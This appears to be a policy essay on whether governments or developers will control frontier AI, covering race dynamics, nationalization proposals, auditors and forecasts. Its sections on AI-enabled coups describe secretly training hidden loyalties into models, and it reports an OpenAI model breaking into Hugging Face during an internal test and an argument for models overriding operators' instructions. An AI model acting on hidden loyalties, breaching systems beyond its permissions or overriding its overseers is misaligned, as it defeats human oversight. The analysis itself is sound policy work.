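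But a state project may race other states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by people who call for an American project to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Hiding the project would be difficult, because it would need enormous amounts of power and equipment. The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal the research, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

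Losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat armies would be catastrophic, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country should prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, which means a country needs to think its rival is only a little more than 11% likely to hold back.

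That result depends heavily on how good or bad it would be to win alone. If winning alone is worth 9, a country should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. If it is worth more than 10, racing is always better and the prisoner's dilemma returns. A president who trusts American engineers to control superintelligence, and American institutions to use it well, could easily put the value that high.

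Later work has developed both parts of the argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

This objection applies to a government that takes over AI in order to win the race. It is much weaker against a government that restrains private companies and builds nothing itself. Leaving the companies alone doesn't avoid the race, since they already compete with Chinese developers. The safety argument works only if the government wants to slow down and each country can check on the other. Trump has ruled out slowing down. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but today the same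 data centres can both train the next model and serve customers.

### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares a merged project with several competing ones. It concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but stresses how uncertain this is.

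| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | Only between teams | Between companies, though rules can limit it and some may compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could widen the US lead, but China might pool its own | Smaller US lead, but less provocation |
| Theft of weights | Fewer systems to defend and better security, but more determined attackers | More targets, though the government could help protect them |
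| Concentration of power | One group holds the best AI and works closely with the president | Rivals can expose abuses and have reason to sell wide access |

Part of the worry about power is that AI could enable coups. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes power has so far needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace those people. A leader might openly build an AI workforce that obeys only the leader, or someone might secretly train a loyalty into a model that others rely on. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover or hack its opponents.

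A head of state is best placed to demand an AI's open loyalty, because officials already have to follow a president's lawful orders. A company insider is better placed to hide a loyalty in a model during training, and can use a new model for months before outsiders see it. Either could secure an AI's loyalty, but a state project would combine the best AI with an army, and no domestic rival would have both the skills and the motive to detect a hidden loyalty.

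Having several projects creates a different danger, because each one might build a system that nobody can control. If three developers each ran an independent 5% risk of this, the chance that at least one built such a system would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The real risks aren't independent, since developers use similar methods. A single project hurrying to beat China might also run a risk well above 5%. The calculation therefore supports merging only if the merged project would be about as careful as the separate ones.

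Competition also protects against a coup only while the competitors stay close. If one developer's models began to improve their successors much faster than anyone else's, two other companies would offer little protection. Amodei's proposed waiting period would reduce this risk by slowing the leader most.

Models that refuse illegal orders would help whether governments or developers decide. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligent system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse unlawful commands. Reason argues that developers should build respect for civil liberties into their models, as privacy activists built it into encryption. But someone has to choose those principles, and the D.C. Circuit has upheld a supplier's exclusion from military work partly because its model might refuse instructions. A government that punishes suppliers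 for such refusals weakens one of the few protections that would still work if it controlled every model.

### Innovation and national security

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that companies find out by competing. If the government owned part of these companies, he says, officials would have to decide which firms and technical methods deserved support, and would tend to protect the ones they had chosen. He objects to small stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as full ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general rules.

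Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) warns against overestimating today's leading companies. In the 2010s, politicians wanted to treat Facebook as a public utility because they thought its dominance would last, but teenagers moved to other apps. The magazine also complains that the right justifies public control on grounds of national security and the left on grounds of democracy, yet both ask for company shares and veto power.

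Facebook is a useful warning about market share but not about danger, because people could leave Facebook but can't opt out of an attack on the power grid. A developer also bears only a small part of the harm from such an attack, and it lacks information that officials have, such as which government networks are vulnerable and what foreign intelligence services can already do. Even the thresholds for which models need review are classified under the June 2026 order, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), so a company can't set them alone.

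Other thresholds depend on judgment rather than information. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) criticises a draft bill from Anthropic that would have regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He treats this as permission to kill the first 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model doesn't excuse smaller harms, and victims could still sue over them. But a company has no special expertise in how many deaths should count as a catastrophe, and a legislature is better placed to choose the number.

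Officials can also waste their advantages. In June they took Fable 5 offline over flaws it could find, though Anthropic says eight other models could find them too. The national security argument depends on skilled testers and on decision-makers who listen to them, and such decision-makers have been scarcer than skilled testers. Even with both, the argument supports only a veto over dangerous releases, so it does little to weaken Thierer's case against letting officials choose what to build.

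### Ownership and the profits

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the public should take ownership of the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls this a "sovereignty question" and wants to use the Defense Production Act to do it. However, the Act gives no clear power to seize a company, and the Constitution requires compensation.

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singapore bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a more moderate case in The Business Times in May 2026. They discuss it in *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS podcast episode on whether the public should own all or much of the industry. They argue that the public deserves a dividend because governments paid for decades of the underlying research and ordinary people produced the text and images in the training data. They also compare AI to nuclear technology,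 which states control because it can generate power and destroy cities.

Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, a reply in The Straits Times, asks what a government would nationalize. He argues that the danger Baig and Annett describe comes from frontier models, whereas chips and data centres raise problems of supply, and the thousands of small firms that build applications carry little catastrophic risk and need competition. Governments also cannot fence off open models as they can uranium, because people have already copied the models onto computers everywhere. Khanna wants the state to act as referee, with compulsory tests before high-risk systems go into use, independent audits and incident reports. But he is closer to Baig and Annett than this suggests, since he ends the column, as reprinted in The Business Times, by saying that the state must "hold the keys" to the few systems capable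 of a meltdown.

A government could share in AI profits by taxing them, without owning the companies. But a tax on profits might miss most of the gains, because a developer like Anthropic can become very valuable while reporting little or no profit. A government that owned shares would gain as their value rose. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax that the largest AI companies would pay in shares, giving the government votes and board seats. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* puts half the equity of the top seven companies at about $2.5 trillion, or some $7,300 per American. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year would give each person about $290, a modest sum unless the companies grow much larger, as supporters of public ownership expect.

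A government that owns shares in AI developers benefits when they grow faster, so it has less reason to slow them down for safety. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) prefers small, non-voting stakes in firms that receive public support. To limit the conflict between the government's roles as shareholder, customer and regulator, Kalash would put the stakes in a separate fund, with strong barriers between the fund's managers and the regulators.

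*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them, when they would be cheap to buy. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator.) But taxpayers could then inherit the companies' debts and lawsuits. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, suspects that developers want this, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). He says they started to welcome government involvement when copyright claims and cheap open models threatened their finances.

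### Auditors, public computing and shared projects

Of the mixed designs, lawmakers have taken licensed auditors the furthest. Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). In September California passed rules for auditors. They can't check their own earlier work, but the state doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

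The federal FRONTIER Act would go further. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to undergo continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The assessors would also examine how a company uses its models internally. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or release, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill.

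Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, wants licensed assessors to compete and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. Competition should improve their methods, but it could also reward leniency, because developers would choose and pay the assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings failed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, raises the same conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to do the reviews itself. That would remove the conflict, but the government's testing centre has too few staff.

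Auditors also need someone to act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Fathom sees a related gap in the FRONTIER Act, which gives officials few ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent. Letting officials order repairs by a deadline would fill much of that gap.

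Keeping several developers under one public overseer would preserve competition, but a president could still pressure all of them at once. More openness about the government's own conduct would help. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a register of every government programme that uses frontier AI, in which officials could classify the contents of an entry but not its existence. A similar register of reviews and orders would show Congress how often officials intervene, though the question of when they should intervene would remain open.

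A government could instead own the data centres that developers need and leave the models to them. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim recalls that Congress rejected Henry Ford's 1921 bid for federal factories and a lease on a dam on the Tennessee River. It later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public company that supplied cheap power to the region. Public data centres could similarly serve universities and small developers. But whoever allocated the chips could favour obedient companies, as Chinese officials can now.

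Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores an AGI project run jointly by several governments. One version would follow Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which countries held shares and votes roughly in proportion to their use of the network. This would give allies a say that they lacked when the United States suspended Fable 5. But the United States would probably hold the largest share, and unless China joined, the project could provoke the same race that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

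## Predictions of how the balance will shift

Most forecasters expect one large crisis, or a series of small ones, to determine which of these designs is adopted, and few expect governments and developers to choose calmly. They disagree about who will be in charge afterwards. Many of their predictions have deadlines between 2027 and 2030, so events up to December 2026 can test only some of them.

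### One national project

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in "The Project", Part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He didn't think this required formal nationalization, and suggested that the companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

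His main reason was espionage. He thought no private company could protect its weights and research from a determined Chinese effort. He also thought that superintelligence would be a weapon and would need a military chain of command, and that regulation would be too slow once AI was improving itself. He expected a frightening demonstration to convince Washington, perhaps one in which a model hacked critical systems by itself.

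The predicted demonstration came roughly on schedule, when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July. But the government responded with voluntary tests, an 18-day export order and a one-page accord. The leading developers remain separate companies, and Congress has not funded a project.

Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, and he expected officials to be late, as they were with the atomic bomb. Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter in August 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi then got $6,000 for his research, but the full effort didn't begin until December 1941, 28 months after the letter. If the Mythos announcement was the equivalent of Einstein's letter, the same delay would end in August 2028, still within Aschenbrenner's window. One difference is that companies are already building frontier AI, whereas no company was building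 the bomb in 1939.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a more detailed, month-by-month story about a fictional leading developer called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it as their best guess, although they were much less certain about events after 2026.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI research into one group | Chinese developers remain separate and mostly private |
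| Late 2026 | The Pentagon slowly expands its contracts with OpenBrain | The Pentagon signed contracts in 2025, then excluded Anthropic |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps its best model from the public | Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 and sold a safer version in June |
| February 2027 | China steals the model; the president considers nationalization and decides against it | No such theft is publicly known; Trump has discussed buying shares |
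| August 2027 | Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to give rivals' data centres to OpenBrain | Hegseth threatened to use the Act in February 2026, for a different purpose |
| October 2027 | Officials and executives run OpenBrain through a joint committee | No developer has such a committee |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the scenario's timelines and found the story far-fetched, revisited it in April 2026. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists many parallels with real events, some of them loose. In the scenario, officials have "AI safety sympathizers" removed from a developer they otherwise trust, and the update compares this to the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. But Anthropic lost its military work because it refused a contract term. The Defense Production Act parallel is also loose, because Hegseth wanted to change the terms on which one company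 sold its model, while the fictional officials want to pool chips.

The scenario is more accurate about how oversight fails. Its British testers never see OpenBrain's strongest model because their agreement covers only models that outsiders will use. The US order of June 2026 leaves a similar gap for models that aren't released, because it counts its 30 days back from a planned release. In the scenario, the president also listens to technology executives, who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Similarly, Trump rejected a tougher order in May 2026 after David Sacks raised concerns.

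The most important error in *AI 2027* so far is its assumption that one company, OpenBrain, would dominate. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledged in January that several developers were competing for the lead, and gave OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Closer competition would change the politics as well as the technology. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to shut down the projects of five trailing developers and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. If three developers were close together, the president would have no obvious company to favour, and the others would be strong enough to fight back.

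The later events in the AI 2027 scenario may still happen, but after their predicted dates. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the joint committee appears 30 months after the April 2025 publication date. At 65% of the pace, it would appear after 46 months, in February 2029. By April 2026, however, two of the scenario's authors had moved their own forecasts earlier again by about a year and a half. Political events may not follow that timetable either, since the threat to use the Defense Production Act came 18 months earlier than in the scenario.

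### Control by degrees

The idea of soft nationalization comes from a different 2024 forecast, which called a Manhattan Project for AI unlikely. It argued that a takeover would damage the American lead and that the government could meet its security needs with milder tools. It predicted that officials would use more and stronger tools as the danger grew, with total nationalization as a last resort. It sorted the tools into thirteen groups, each ranging from mild to severe.

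| Levers | From mild to severe | US use on developers by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring; officials based inside companies | By agreement: pre-release tests |
| Management | Advisers; government-appointed executives | None |
| Joint work | Contracts; merger into a federal agency | By agreement: military and intelligence work |
| Development | Reports on training runs; a ban on research | None since Trump revoked Biden's order |
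| Customers | Disclosure of customers; the state as sole distributor | Binding: the Fable 5 order |
| Uses | Reports on uses; bans on risky uses | The Pentagon sought fewer limits |
| Compute | Reports on capacity; state-owned data centres | Binding: export rules for chips |
| Staff | Security clearances; conscription | Binding: the Fable 5 order also covered foreign staff |
| Research | Classification; state ownership of discoveries | None publicly known |
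| Cybersecurity | Incident reports; government audits | By agreement: secure storage during reviews |
| Containment | Isolated test systems; an official off switch | By agreement: the September accord |
| Shares | A minority stake; full purchase | None |
| Profits | Special taxes; a cap on investors' returns | None |

Officials have bound developers with three of these groups, used four by agreement, and not used the other five. On permitted uses, the Pentagon tried to remove a developer's own ban, the opposite of the forecast, which had the government banning risky uses such as autonomous weapons. The list also omits the supply chain designation, one of the harshest steps the government has taken, because the forecast did not predict that officials would punish a supplier by refusing to buy from it.

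The prediction that the United States would not slow down without a deal that included China was right. In September, Trump rejected the developers' calls for a slower pace, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," CoinGape reported.

A forecast is hard to disprove if everything from a contract to a board seat counts as progress. Its clearest testable claim is that government control will keep growing, and the record on that is uneven. Officials have repeatedly introduced strong measures and then dropped them. Biden's reporting requirement lasted 15 months, the order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the worldwide chip rule of January 2025 never took effect. Still, each episode has had some lasting effect, such as the conditions on Anthropic's future releases.

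The Cairo Review makes the idea more precise by predicting an order of events. Its essay expects US control to rise through three stages:

1. Visibility, in which developers must report on their models, large computing clusters and accidents.
2. Conditional permission, in which the government gets access to training runs and a say over risky releases and who may use them.
3. Operational integration, in which developers do classified work in secure facilities and the government directs some of their capacity.

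The stages have not arrived in that order. In June 2026 the government was already deciding who could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, a second-stage power, while federal law still did not require developers to report anything. Anthropic had engineers inside the National Security Agency, which belongs to the third stage. The essay came out after the Fable 5 order, so only later events can test its predictions. It predicted that the dispute would lead to a more formal review process and pressure for mandatory reporting. The August framework was more formal but still voluntary and secret, and under the September accord companies report to their own boards.

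The essay also names four triggers that could take the United States to the third stage or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, AI research or strategic planning. Mythos did this for hacking.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability. OpenAI's accidental break-in came close, since it happened during an internal test.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models. It relies on them more each year, but it could still replace Claude.
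- A shock comes from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large loophole in chip controls. The overseas chip rentals that led to the November rule were a loophole of this kind.

One trigger has clearly occurred and the others have partly occurred, but there has been no general move to the third stage. The triggers are either weaker than the essay suggests or take longer than six months to have an effect.

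The end point it considers most likely is a sector like the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. Aschenbrenner would count a similar arrangement as his government-led project, since he mentions Boeing as a model. Their main disagreement is whether the leading developers will still compete with one another.

### Companies that keep their power

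Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, doubts that states will recover all the power they have lost. In 2021 he called the emerging order "technopolar", because a few technology companies set the rules of digital life and hold powers that once belonged to states. He thought states might regain control, companies might win it, or states might fade away. By 2025 he was warning that technology companies and the US government were fusing their power.

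Developers still decide what to train and how to use it internally, and the September accord leaves them to write their own minimum standards. Anthropic even vets the government teams that want Mythos 5.2. But the Commerce Department cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's newest models with one letter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a company rivals a state.

Bremmer's later version of the technopolar idea fits 2026 better. The White House helped to restore Nvidia's chief executive, and six technology leaders signed the president's accord. But a theory that companies and governments are growing together does not predict which side will give way when they disagree. The revenue at stake is a better explanation than the technopolar idea for why Anthropic refused the Pentagon but not the Commerce Department.

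### Odds from forecasting sites

On Kalshi, a real-money exchange, traders can bet on whether the US government will take "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030. They put the chance at 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), and at 40% in June, according to Octagon AI. Only 419 contracts had changed hands, each worth at most a dollar. In April the price dropped nine points and recovered two days later, with no known cause.

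In June, 39 forecasters on Manifold, which uses play money, gave a 65% chance that the government would nationalize a top US developer by 2030 (CoinRithm, *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*). Nationalizing a company should be less likely than taking control of any one AI project, so at least one of these markets is badly wrong.

Another Manifold question, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, comes closest to a bet on mandatory licensing, because its definition of soft nationalization includes federal licensing of large training runs. In September 2025, users gave a 78% chance of soft nationalization and a 47% chance of hard nationalization for at least one frontier developer by 2030. The forecasts on Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* were 75% and 40% the next month, but only two people had answered.

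Manifold users put the chance of hard nationalization at 21% for OpenAI, 25% for Anthropic, 19% for Google DeepMind, 30% for xAI and 39% for any other frontier developer. If these were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 80%. Users put it at 47%, so they may have expected the government to take over several companies together or none, though prices in thinly traded markets are often inconsistent.

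New arguments can also move these odds without any new event. The probability on the Manifold question *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* rose 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essay, and it was 37% in November 2024.

A 40% or higher chance of a government takeover looks too high. No US official has taken over the management of a developer, and Congress has not voted on any bill to allow it. The odds of licensing are easier to defend, because the head of a leading developer now wants the government to have the power to block training.

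### Danger, accidents and military need

These forecasters all stress the influence of dangerous capabilities. Such capabilities lead governments to take more control over how models are released and used, but do much less to make them slow development. A model that can break into critical systems gives officials a reason to restrict it, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but also a reason to want it, as the National Security Agency did with Mythos. Officials who hope to use the next hacking model have little reason to stop its training.

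A major accident could shift power to governments faster than anything else. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress went from near-indifference to spending more than a tenth of national income within weeks. In a closer parallel, 69 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed a law that moved airport screening from private contractors to federal employees.

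An AI accident that killed people would probably lead officials to rush out binding rules within months. The far milder break-in at Hugging Face led to internal pauses, a proposed kill-switch law and voluntary promises. The effect of a fatal accident would also depend on who was blamed. If a military system killed civilians after the Pentagon had removed a developer's limits, the public might want companies to have more say over how the state uses their models.

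Even if the military depends on AI, the government has the advantage over developers when several offer similarly capable models, because it can switch suppliers. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it. If a single developer had a model that the others couldn't match, it could set terms for a while, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. But a government has the strongest motive to take control of a supplier it can't replace, so the developer's advantage would last only until officials lost patience.

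### Research that outsiders can't see

Recursive self-improvement pushes power towards developers at first, because it makes internal use the most important of the six decisions, and officials have no regular view of it. It would also make reviews go out of date, because by the time officials had finished with one model, the developer would be working with something quite different. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research on better training methods tenfold by June 2027 and fiftyfold by September. A 30-day review would therefore span about ten months of ordinary progress in those methods at the June speed, and about four years at the September speed.

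Those speeds are guesses. The Cairo Review made a prediction that is easier to check, suggesting in June 2026 that a moment of recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. It also warned that the moment would have no clear start, so people may still disagree in June 2027 about whether it has come.

The automation of AI research could later help a government. In *AI 2027*, the White House finds it easy to ignore AI that only doubles or triples the pace of research, but becomes alarmed once AI does most of the work. By then, a threat by the developer's staff to quit together would do little to deter a government takeover. If research accelerates gradually, Congress would have time to set rules in advance, but a sudden acceleration would favour whoever held the model weights and chips when officials noticed.

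### Money, expertise and open models

Developers' wealth protects them while it lasts. It pays for lawyers, lobbyists and researchers, and it made the loss of the Pentagon contract bearable. Since November, pension savers and index funds have also owned parts of Anthropic, so a government seizure of the company would cost many voters money.

But much of this wealth depends on continued growth. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October, noted that Anthropic's computing commitments reported at the time came to at least $518 billion, and that the company could not cancel about 80% of them. That 80% is at least $414 billion, or roughly six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company with such bills will resist any long pause, whether a regulator or its own safety staff proposes it.

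If revenue stalled, the same bills would push developers to seek money from the state. Fortune (2026) called a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The government would then gain control because a developer had failed commercially, which is not the likely route in any of the main forecasts.

The state's lack of expertise leaves most technical choices with developers, but officials who can't judge a model may still restrict it with the bluntest tool they have, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. With more skilled testers, the government would intervene more often but more narrowly, since the testers could approve most models quickly and explain what was wrong with the rest. Testers could use AI to do more with a small staff, but they would be buying it from the companies they were testing.

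Open-weight models weaken the influence of both governments and leading developers over frontier AI. Aschenbrenner expected these models to trail the leading ones by a couple of years, but the lag is four to eight months, which undermines his case for a project built on secrecy. A government that locked up the best American model would keep its capabilities scarce for at most eight months or so. Tighter control at home also makes Chinese models more attractive abroad, as the Cairo Review warned. Officials may therefore focus more on restricting chips and repairing vulnerable software, and less on supervising each release. If a criminal group does serious harm with an open model, however, Congress might instead restrict American developers for a danger they did not create.

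### Courts and elections

Courts affect lasting arrangements more than short ones. Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures against Anthropic within weeks, but the two courts took about six months to reach their main rulings, and the Fable 5 order ended before any judge ruled on it. A president can usually get a few weeks of control over a company but would need a statute to run one for years, so the courts indirectly strengthen Congress.

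The D.C. Circuit could shift this balance soon. If the full court overturns the ruling for the Pentagon, developers can refuse military terms with less fear of exclusion. If it lets the ruling stand, other departments can cite a case in which judges deferred to the executive on the design of a commercial model.

Trump can veto what the new Democratic Congress passes, but only until January 2029. His successor will take office then, within the period that most of the bets cover, and will inherit the export powers Trump used in 2026 and any shares the government has bought. The voluntary accord could disappear as quickly as Biden's reporting requirement did.

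Aschenbrenner thought the pressure for state control would continue whichever party held power. The record partly supports him. Seventeen months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the Trump administration took a finished model off the market, which the Biden administration never did.
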